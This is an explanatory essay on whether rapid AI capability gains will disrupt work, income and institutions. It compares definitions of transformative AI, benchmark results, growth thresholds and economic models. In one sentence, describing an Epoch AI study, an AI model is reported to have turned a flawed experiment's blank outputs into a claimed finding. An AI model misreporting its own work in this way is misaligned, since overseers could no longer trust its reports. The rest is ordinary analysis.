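# Is Rapid AI Progress Enough to Disrupt Society, and How Large a Change Counts as Disruption?

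## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved so quickly in the past few years that economists, computer scientists and governments now argue about how it will affect society. Part of the argument is about disaster, and the rest is about whether rapid gains in what AI systems can do will upend work, income and public institutions, and whether those gains are enough on their own to do so.

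*Capability gain* means an increase in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses the new abilities. *Disruption* means a large, hard-to-reverse change in how people work and earn or in how governments rule them. People disagree about how large the change has to be.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that AI will disrupt society if it improves far enough and fast enough, whatever firms, workers and governments prefer. The weak version is that rapid improvement makes disruption likely, provided that people adopt AI about as readily as they adopt other useful technologies.

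A single clear case of rapid progress without disruption would disprove the strong form, while the weak form could still be true, with that case as an exception. In practice, a defender of either form can reply that disruption has not happened yet, so both forms need a deadline. The weak form is easy to accept over a century but is a bold prediction over five years.

Defenders of the strong form accept that AI must be used before it can change an economy, but they think that once AI is capable enough, adoption will follow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out the reasoning in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND. A highly capable system could adapt to the organisation that buys it, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow its own deployment, while commercial and military rivalry pushes reluctant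 organisations to adopt it too. This makes the strong form hard to test, because its defenders can say that today's adoption figures only describe weaker systems.

Neither form of the claim is about catastrophe, meaning mass death or permanent loss of human control. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares the dangers of AI with those of nuclear technology and its economic effects with those of the Industrial Revolution, and argues that both comparisons can hold at once. But catastrophe and economic disruption could each happen without the other. A country could lose half its office jobs in ten years without a single death. A small group could use a dangerous model that hardly anyone else had to kill many people before AI had any measurable effect on the economy. Evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore not evidence that it will reorganise the economy, and a stable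 labour market is only weak evidence that AI is safe.

### From capability to effect

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often treat as one: when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when firms build that ability into common products and workflows; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

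For judging disruption it helps to cut the chain more finely. Take an imaginary translation agency with ten translators.

1. **What AI can do.** A new model translates contracts as well as a professional does.
2. **What people use it for.** The agency's clients accept machine translation for manuals but refuse it for contracts. Adoption is the share of the work AI could do for which people actually use it.
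3. **How much each use gains.** A translator who has to check every line saves a third of her time on a manual and not all of it.
4. **Whom it displaces.** The agency can take on more work with the same staff, let three people go, or simply stop hiring beginners.
5. **How institutions respond.** A court may insist on a human signature, a union may bargain over the savings, and a government may pay for retraining or do nothing.

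The gain in output from AI is the product of what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much each use gains, so if any of these stays near zero, the total stays small however fast the others grow. Displacement and the institutional response then determine whether that gain greatly changes people's lives. As a rough test of this last step, Makrehchi asks whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or break down within months. The later factors can also affect the earlier ones, since a licensing rule or a strike can reduce adoption.

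The gain from each use is easy to overestimate, because somebody has to read what the AI produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied this among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) produce. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

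The three main positions in the debate disagree about which step between AI progress and social disruption, if any, is likely to fail. The first holds that capability gains are enough, because better systems drive adoption and leave institutions little time to steer it. The second holds that adoption sets the pace, because regulation, liability and the slow work of reorganising firms delay use however good the system is. The third expects the gain from each use to shrink as the tasks AI cannot do become the constraint, since plenty of one task often makes up poorly for a shortage of another (economists call this a low elasticity of substitution).

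### How fast capability has risen

The speed of AI progress can be measured, and mathematics shows the fastest gains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains a set of research-level problems called FrontierMath Tier 4. The hardest problems in the wider FrontierMath collection would take a specialist several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of Tier 4 in late 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent in early 2026, a record at the time, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent in September 2026.

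Part of the last jump comes from repairs to the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 more in June 2026, leaving 43, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Before then, a model could have lost the point for a right answer to a faulty problem. But the repairs cannot account for most of the rise from 13 to 98.

AI has also settled questions that, unlike those problems, had no known answer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. To find out how common such results were, Epoch AI asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to pick 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered important and hard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the September results. With $300 of computing per problem,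 and every proof required to pass an automatic checker, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and four other models solved none. Repeated attempts with bigger budgets brought Astra's total to 5, at a total computing cost of over $220,000.

The Remote Labor Index consists of jobs from the freelance market, whereas no customer ordered any of this mathematics. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. An AI agent attempts each project, and human evaluators compare its finished work with the professional's. The index's automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

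When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent did 2.5 percent of the freelance jobs in it at least as well as the professional. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In November, the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* put the newest model at 41.3 percent, about sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. The same table gives GPT-6 Astra 20.8 percent, even though that model had solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, so a mathematics score is a poor guide to how much paid work a system can do.

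The index also allows a rough cost comparison. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and the human work was worth about $580 per project on average. Only about one in six of Fable 5's results was acceptable, so each acceptable result would have cost about $950 if every run had used its full allowance. Most runs used less, so the true figure was lower, but a client would still have had to find the acceptable result among the six. The Center tested an AI judge for this task, and it accepted 17.9 percent of the work of another model, GPT-5.5, while human judges had accepted about 6 percent. At an automation rate of 41 percent, the same full allowance would put the computing cost at about $366 per acceptable result, less than the average value of the human work.

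The Center found that models were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. At the time of its tests, models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would have taken a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

Even the Remote Labor Index measures capability rather than adoption. It gives the share of projects an agent could complete if clients handed them over, not the share clients have stopped paying people to do. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, looked at the market itself and found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

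Unlike most jobs, freelance projects also come with a self-contained brief. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked them against the standard for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of their work. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then reported the blanks as a finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the newest from both companies, and none met the standard.

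They explain the gap between test scores and economic effect by a threshold. Work that is two-thirds right still needs a person to find and fix the errors, so it saves little. Once a model passes the threshold on a task, the person hands the task over. Epoch AI had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test for this reason, and now partly automates it. If many tasks behave this way, capability could rise steadily for years with little economic effect and then have a large effect in a short time. A quiet labour market would therefore not prove that no change is coming, though the threshold explanation doesn't establish when the change would happen.

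### Economic terms

People who argue about the size of the effect use a few economic measures, and the same event can look large on one and small on another.

*Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is the percentage by which that value rises from one year to the next, adjusted for inflation. An economy whose yearly GDP rises from $1,000 billion to $1,020 billion at constant prices has grown by 2 percent.

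*Productivity*, without further qualification, usually means output per hour of work. If the ten translators go from 1,000 pages a week to 1,500 in the same hours, their productivity has risen by half. Total output may rise by less. Suppose the agency can find customers for only 1,050 pages a week and keeps seven translators to produce them. Productivity is still up by half, but output is up by only 5 percent, and three translators have lost their jobs.

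*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital (machines, buildings, software) explains. Economists obtain it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours of work by 1 percent, and 40 percent of income goes to the owners of capital. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 for total factor productivity (TFP). The subtraction matters for AI because building many data centres raises a country's GDP even before anyone uses them.

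The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. It can also be calculated for a single firm. If the agency adds $1 million of value in a year and pays $600,000 of it in wages, its labour share is 60 percent. If three of its ten translators leave, and pay per translator and value added stay the same, the share falls to 42 percent. GDP growth would not show this change.

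*Automation* means that AI does a task in a worker's place, and *augmentation* means that it helps the worker do it. A translation agency that sends out machine translations without reading them has automated the task. If a translator corrects the machine's draft first, the AI has augmented her work. The difference depends on how people use a system, so the same model can do both.

Augmentation does not guarantee anybody's job, though it is often the more comforting word. The agency can manage without the other three translators because AI helps each of the seven who remain. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, while junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Few other employers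 are likely to look like this yet, because Anthropic builds these systems and has arranged its work around them.

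## How large a change has to be to count as disruptive

People who disagree about whether AI will disrupt society often have changes of very different sizes in mind. Some mean another industrial revolution, others something like the internet, and others a bad decade for office workers. A future that easily meets one of these standards can fall far short of another.

### Comparisons with past revolutions

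*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) sets a demanding and widely used standard. It defines *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority.

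Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in several ways. It might be able to do all the work human scientists would do to develop a technology that sets off such a transition. It might be able to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons might drive the transition themselves.

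The criterion about jobs and wages includes a number, but it concerns what AI can do, so a system could meet it even if few employers used that system. Karnofsky thought such abilities would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He assumed that capability would lead to economic effects, which others dispute. The criterion also refers to the jobs of 2016, so AI could meet it while most people still had work, doing tasks that hardly existed then.

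Most people who read the short definition pictured too small a change, so Open Philanthropy later published a note to correct them. The note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any that came with the Black Death, the two world wars or the later "second and third industrial revolutions". Open Philanthropy adds that by 1810 the eventual effect of the industrial revolution may have been nearly certain, though most of it had yet to happen. If so, an enormous change can become unavoidable before it shows up in any statistic. But nobody could have checked this in 1810, and a forecast that AI will soon make some later change unavoidable would be just as hard to check.

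Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a scale with room for smaller changes. They start from *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Electricity qualifies, because hospitals and trade now depend on it and removing it would probably kill a great many people. They then separate three levels by how many parts of life a change reaches and how extreme it is:

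- **Narrowly transformative AI** irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative AI** changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity is one sign of it.
- **Radically transformative AI** sharply shifts the measures of human progress themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

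Karnofsky's transformative AI is at the top of this scale, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative" for a change about the size of electricity. Two people can therefore use the same word for changes of vastly different sizes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also find no clear case of a single technology causing a radical transformation, though clusters of technologies seem to have done so. They suggest that AI may be more like a cluster than a single invention.

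The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks forecasters to place AI on a similar scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The question is easy to answer, but two forecasters who both choose level 8 may disagree about how electricity changed society.

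### Growth thresholds

A growth rate is less open to that kind of disagreement. Tom Davidson, in a report he summarised for Open Philanthropy in 2021, defines *explosive growth* as growth of world output by 30 percent a year. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent, it would double every two to three years. Davidson illustrates this with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

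His colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" in yet another sense, to mean AI that drives world economic growth to 20 to 30 percent a year.

The industrial revolution would not meet a threshold of 30 percent annual growth. On Davidson's account, the world economy took hundreds of years to double before about 1700 and 20 to 30 years by 1900, so growth never came near 30 percent. Growth did become roughly ten times faster, which matches the acceleration that 30 percent growth would represent today, but this took about two centuries. The threshold is therefore a fair definition of "another industrial revolution" if what matters is how many times faster the economy grows.

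The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks counted AI as transformative if world GDP in some year exceeded the highest figure for any earlier year by 15 percent. Using the highest earlier year as the baseline excludes rebounds from deep recessions. They also asked about a looser condition, that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or bring about a comparably profound change, "in economic terms or otherwise". The superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave that a 13 percent chance by 2070, compared with 3.75 percent for the growth condition. Many of them evidently thought that AI could replace human labour without growth ever reaching 15 percent.

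Thresholds also differ in whose output they count and for how long. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas point to a bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett asks in *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* whether world output will rise by 30 percent or more in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. One such year would equal about nine years of ordinary growth. If growth then returned to normal, the total gain would be far smaller than if output kept doubling every two or three years.

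### Why a small rate can be a large change

Moll and Imas recommend starting from levels, meaning how rich people will be at some date, and only then working out the growth rate:

annual growth rate = (final output ÷ starting output)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Suppose output doubles in 15 years. The fifteenth root of 2 is about 1.047, so growth is 4.7 percent a year. For output to rise tenfold in the same time, it has to grow by 16.6 percent a year. If it kept that up for another 15 years, it would be a hundred times its starting level. The same formula shows what the usual thresholds imply:

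| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 percent | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 8 times | 66 times |
| 16.6 percent | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

A rise in annual economic growth from 2 to 4.7 percent would make a large difference to incomes within 15 years. If incomes grew in line with output, a household on $60,000 would have about $81,000 after 15 years at the lower rate and $120,000 at the higher one. Moll and Imas suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and call even that "massive". Predictions of double-digit growth are common among people who work in AI, so readers could easily mistake economists who expect 4 or 5 percent for sceptics.

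Even if AI raised annual growth from 2 to 3 percent for only ten years, output would stay about 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. For a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States', that is around $3 trillion a year.

The larger predictions also require fast growth. Moll and Imas note that growth would pick up gradually, so the later years would have to make up for the earlier ones. If output grew by 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling it by year 15 would take growth of 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten. Increasing it tenfold by then would take nearly 25 percent a year.

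### Jobs and occupations

Most people would notice a change in their work before they noticed one in GDP. An obvious threshold is unemployment higher than in past recessions. In the United States, the highest rate between the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic was 10.8 percent, in late 1982, so a rate of 12 or 15 percent that lasted for years would clearly count as disruption.

The unemployment rate is an incomplete measure of disruption because it counts only people who are looking for work and have none. It leaves out a translator who retires early, another who takes a job at half the pay, and a graduate who stays at university because nobody is hiring. It also doesn't show why people are out of work.

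The rate of occupational change is better at picking up those who move. One common version adds up how much each occupation's share of total employment has risen or fallen, ignoring the direction, and divides by two:

occupational change = ½ × sum of the changes in each occupation's share

Suppose a town has 100 workers, with 40 in offices, 30 in shops and 30 in care. Ten years later, 20 work in offices, 30 in shops and 50 in care. The office share has fallen by 20 points and the care share has risen by 20, so a fifth of the jobs are now in a different occupation, and occupational change is 20 percent. Unemployment may still be zero at both dates. Comparing the 20 percent with earlier decades would show whether it is a lot. But the measure depends on job titles, so it misses a bookkeeper who keeps her title while software takes over most of her former work.

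Neither measure has a threshold as familiar as 30 percent growth. Karnofsky does give a number, "more than half of all wages", but it describes what AI could do to the labour market rather than what has happened there.

### Changed norms and institutions

In the philosophy of technology, Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, describes social disruption as the breakdown of a stable equilibrium in social relations, institutions, values or basic concepts. He finds the sense of "disruptive" used in business studies too narrow to cover such changes. That sense usually follows the management scholar Clayton Christensen, who applied the word to products that start out worse than the established ones, appeal to a small market and later take over. One of Hopster's examples of social disruption is the mechanical ventilator, which kept patients' bodies functioning after their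 brains had failed and so challenged the distinction between being alive and being dead.

Hopster gives seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is:

- how deeply it affects beliefs, norms and human capacities
- how many areas of life it reaches
- how strongly people feel about what it changes
- how serious the moral questions are
- how much uncertainty it creates
- how fast the change comes
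- how hard it is to reverse

A technology does not have to meet all seven criteria, but it is more disruptive the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. Single-serve coffee capsules disrupted the coffee market in the 1990s but score low, because the ease of making coffee matters little to the quality of a society. Being important to society isn't enough either. Modern life relies heavily on wastewater treatment, but Hopster calls it a socially *sustaining* technology because it supports existing practices rather than upsetting them.

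He also separates disruption from transformation. A transformation is structural and hard to undo, and it can be slow. Disruption is more likely to be sudden, and people go through it before they know what the new arrangement will be. Disruption in this sense doesn't have to be permanent, so Covid-19 was a severe social disruption whether or not its effects last. For Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, permanence is what makes a change transformative.

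The criteria can capture changes that no growth figure would, but they are loose. Hopster leaves open how much weight most of them should have, and because moral controversy counts, a technology that hardly anyone uses could score quite high. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, focus on challenges to people's ability to tell which norms apply and to coordinate with one another. They regard these challenges as a burden in themselves, which some groups have far fewer resources to bear. But they add that a disruptive technology can still lead to moral progress, and they discuss birth control among other cases. Calling AI disruptive in this sense therefore does not settle whether the world would be better without it.

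### Electricity and the internet as test cases

Electrification and the internet are useful tests, because almost everybody agrees that both mattered a great deal.

| Yardstick | Electrification | The internet |
|---|---|---|
| A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | No | No |
| Irreversible change in most aspects of life (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Yes | Probably |
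| World growth of 15 or 30 percent a year | No | No |
| Unemployment above past recessions | In the 1930s, because of the Depression | In 2020, because of the pandemic |
| Occupational change | Large over decades, with many causes | Visible in some trades, with many causes |
| Social disruption (Hopster) | Yes | Yes |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use electricity as a model for the middle level of their scale. They list the internet among general-purpose technologies, which include electricity, but don't place the internet on the scale. Hopster names electric lighting and the internet as historical cases that largely fit his criteria.

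The labour-market rows are the least helpful. US unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, during electrification, and nearly 15 percent in April 2020, when internet use was widespread, but neither technology caused the increase. The internet let many people keep working from home in 2020. Occupational change has the same problem over longer periods, since factories and farms were adopting engines and tractors at the same time as electric light. Using either measure for AI would require separating AI's effect from everything else that happens in the same years.

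Neither case meets a growth threshold, and neither does anything else in the modern economy. If AI also fails to bring 15 percent growth, that would rule out explosive growth, but AI could still matter as much as electricity. Hopster's criteria are too easy to meet, because so many technologies satisfy them to some degree that doing so is little evidence of a large change. A standard between these two would count a large, hard-to-reverse change in how people work or earn as disruptive. Sustained growth of 4 to 5 percent would be good evidence of such a change.

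### What GDP leaves out

GDP is a convenient measure of disruption because governments publish it regularly and economists have estimated it far into the past, but it was slow to reflect even the changes everybody now considers large. In the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), the economist Diane Coyle calls it at best a lagging indicator. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics, and the income gains that economists eventually measured were surprisingly modest.

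One reason is that GDP leaves out benefits nobody pays for. A family that once bought a printed encyclopedia for $1,000 and now uses a free one online has more information, but GDP has lost a $1,000 sale. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* cites the economist Martin Feldstein's 2017 point that smartphones had become far more powerful than the largest computers of the 1960s, yet telecoms' share of GDP had hardly changed. One industry's share is weak evidence by itself, because the gains could have appeared in other industries that used the phones, but it does show that a product can improve greatly without its maker's sales rising to match.

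Revenue understates the growth of AI output because the price of each unit of AI has kept falling. The newsletter Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* quotes an estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025 and that this output, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year, far faster than revenue. Such an estimate is a better measure of production than of benefit. Using 27 times as much AI does not make people 27 times better off, since the extra use may go to tasks worth very little.

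Spending on data centres, by contrast, can make AI's immediate contribution to GDP look too large. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) makes this point and adds that the contribution can also look too small, because companies often book the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense rather than an investment, even though the model may be useful for years.

Some uses of AI change work without adding to output. The Gulf Times piece gives the example of marketing departments that use AI to target their advertising more precisely. If their competitors do the same, the efforts largely cancel out and consumers gain nothing, but the marketers' jobs may still change completely.

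GDP growth can hide losses for most people, just as it can hide a falling labour share. Imagine ten people who each earn $50,000. AI raises their total income from $500,000 to $600,000, but one of them owns the system and now earns $240,000, while the other nine earn $40,000 each. The economy has grown by 20 percent, but nine of the ten people are 20 percent poorer. *Rethinking disruptive technologies* (2026) extends the point to adaptation. New technologies put pressure on people to adapt, and the abilities and resources they need to do so are unevenly spread, so the harms and benefits are too.

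Power can shift with little effect on GDP. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone write that widespread surveillance with existing AI could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, though they think this depends more on politics than on technology. They also cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who defines transformative AI by radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power", so a radical change in power alone would be enough to meet his definition.

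A society can also change radically without fast economic growth. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes how the contraceptive pill gave women much more control over their education and careers and changed norms about family planning and sex before marriage. Some of these changes eventually raised GDP because more women took paid work, but that increase is a poor measure of the pill's importance.

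Flat GDP is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, but that doesn't mean hidden changes must be large. Anyone who claims that AI is transforming society in ways GDP misses still has to show it by some other measure, such as wages, hours of work or who holds power, and say in advance what result would count against the claim.

### How much of the dispute is about words

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the best-known critics of the view that AI will soon upend society. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal technology", a term they also apply to electricity and the internet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call changes of that size transformative. So someone who says AI will be normal and someone who says it will be transformative may expect the same thing.

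In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI to have profound effects. They call it "normal" because they expect those effects to come through a long chain of product development, deployment and institutional change. They do not use the word to mean mundane or predictable, and it implies no limit on how large the effects can eventually be.

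Much of the remaining gap closed when Narayanan and Kapoor talked with some of their opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint statement in Asterisk, says both sides agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution led to machines doing most physical ones. That comes close to Karnofsky's criterion about jobs and wages, so they may be expecting transformative AI in the long run.

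Some critics of *AI as Normal Technology* agree with it about the economy but judge disruption by a different measure. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks it is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She would rather ask whether AI will do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. Employment figures cannot settle this disagreement about which changes matter.

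The two sides still disagree about facts, mostly about dates. The joint statement defines *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal. When the two sides published the statement in November 2025, the *AI 2027* authors thought this more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years.

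## The case that rapid capability gain is enough

Most people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, rely on a three-step argument. First, AI that can do a worker's whole job adds to the supply of labour, so output can grow as fast as companies can build computers. Second, such AI gets past the obstacles that slow the adoption of ordinary software, because it can learn a job by doing it and reorganise a firm or found a new one. Third, AI that can do research speeds up its own improvement, so this could all happen soon.

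Economists have built detailed models of AI as a worker and as a researcher, but have done much less work on whether capable AI removes the obstacles to its own use. Without that work, the models describe what AI could do to an economy if everyone used it.

### AI as added labour

Building more machines cannot by itself keep an economy growing, because machines need people to use them. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of laptops. Handing out more of them raises output at first, but eventually nobody is left to use another one. An AI system that can do a whole office job replaces both the laptop and its user, so the number of available workers does not limit how many such systems can be used.

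Growth theorists call an input *accumulable* if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because firms invest part of what they produce. Davidson argues that human labour was also accumulable until about 1880. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output, so growth sped up over thousands of years. Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. More output made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth in income per person settled at about 2 percent a year. AI workers would make labour accumulable again, because a company could spend its revenue on more of them.

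Growth then stays steady if doubling all the accumulable inputs exactly doubles output, and accelerates if it more than doubles output. Twice as many factories with twice as many workers can make twice as much from the same designs, because any number of factories can use a design at once. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

Suppose an economy has 100 units of machines and AI workers and builds 10 more each year, so its stock grows 10 percent a year. By the time the stock reaches 200, output is 2.2 times as high because technology has also improved. If the economy still invests the same share of its output, it now builds 22 units a year, which is growth of 11 percent. After the next doubling, it builds 48.4 units a year on a stock of 400, or 12.1 percent. If output had only doubled each time, growth would have stayed at 10 percent.

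New ideas are getting harder to find, which works against accelerating growth. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person has kept growing at the same rate. Davidson's models account for this, and growth still accelerates in them under realistic settings, because the number of AI researchers could grow at an increasing rate.

Some of the support for the loop is historical. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that five regions long isolated from one another ranked in the same order by population in 10,000 BCE and by level of technology in 1500. The rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times, though good farmland could have helped both population and technology. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model of the loop to world output since 10,000 BCE, with less success. Growth rose more abruptly around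 the industrial revolution than his model can easily explain, and since 1960 it has been much slower than the model predicts. Davidson attributes the slow recent growth to falling birth rates. That is plausible, but he is explaining a result he already knew, and nobody can test the explanation until rising output can again increase the supply of labour.

Clancy and Besiroglu debated the argument in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. Matt Clancy, an economist, objected that machines have been taking over human tasks for more than a century, from unloading ships to doing arithmetic, while US growth has stayed near 2 percent. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of research and development tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, which then have about 1 percent more workers. If research also becomes 1 percent harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth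 stays the same. Growth becomes explosive only if automation happens much faster than that or reaches every task.

Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, accepted the condition and thought AI would meet it. Each older machine took over a small part of production, and engineers had to design it and fit it into the rest. A single AI system can take on many tasks at once, and companies can expand the computing power behind it by spending more. He gave a 65 percent chance that growth would reach at least ten times its past rate, for at least a decade, once AI could do the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy gave 10 to 20 percent. Both were talking about AI far beyond what existed in 2023, and both expected it to raise growth. They disagreed about how many tasks would remain hard to automate and for how long.

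### How much automation GATE needs

Epoch AI built a model that puts numbers on this. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, follows money around a loop. Investment pays for chips and research, which provide more computing power. With more computing power, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the economy has more "digital workers" for each of them. The extra work raises output, and part of the output goes back into investment. At its default settings, the model calculates output like this:

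output = technology × capital^0.35 × labour^0.65

Here labour is a combination of all the tasks people now do. Labour on the tasks AI can do is the sum of human and digital workers, and labour on the rest is human workers only. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so a shortage of workers on some tasks holds back the whole economy to some extent but doesn't stop it.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), by Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, reports that economic growth may pass 20 percent a year once AI can do about 30 percent of tasks. For growth to pass 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, AI has to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected full automation to produce explosive growth, but they were surprised that growth rose so much earlier.

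The formula helps to explain why. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks, digital workers for those tasks are unlimited, and the people who used to do them spread out over the other 70 percent. The model's combined measure of labour then rises to about 2.5 times its old level, and output rises by the same factor once capital has caught up. An economy growing by 20 percent a year would reach that level in five years. If AI stopped improving at that point, the boom would end. The simulated growth continues because the share of tasks AI can do keeps rising.

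The high growth rates depend on several assumptions:

- An all-seeing planner invests whatever will maximise people's consumption over the long run. For 2025, the planner's choice was to put $25 trillion into AI, about a quarter of world output. The Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was for $500 billion.
- People whose tasks AI takes over move at once to tasks it cannot do. In the example above, labour would rise only about 1.7 times if they could not move.
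- The economy uses digital workers as soon as it pays to do so. Clients, courts and managers cause no delay.
- With enough computing power, AI can do every task, including physical ones. The model doesn't treat robots separately, and AI developers never run short of training data.
- One fixed number describes how well tasks substitute for one another. Epoch AI based it on estimates of how easily whole economies replace labour with capital, which is a related but different quantity.

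The model also leaves out things that would speed up growth. In the model, AI does not improve technology outside its own field, so it finds no new drugs or materials.

Potlogea and Ho tested some of these assumptions. They assumed instead that AI developers undervalue research because others share the benefits, that investors are unsure whether AI will ever get past 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers cannot move. With all three changes, growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still became explosive at around full automation.

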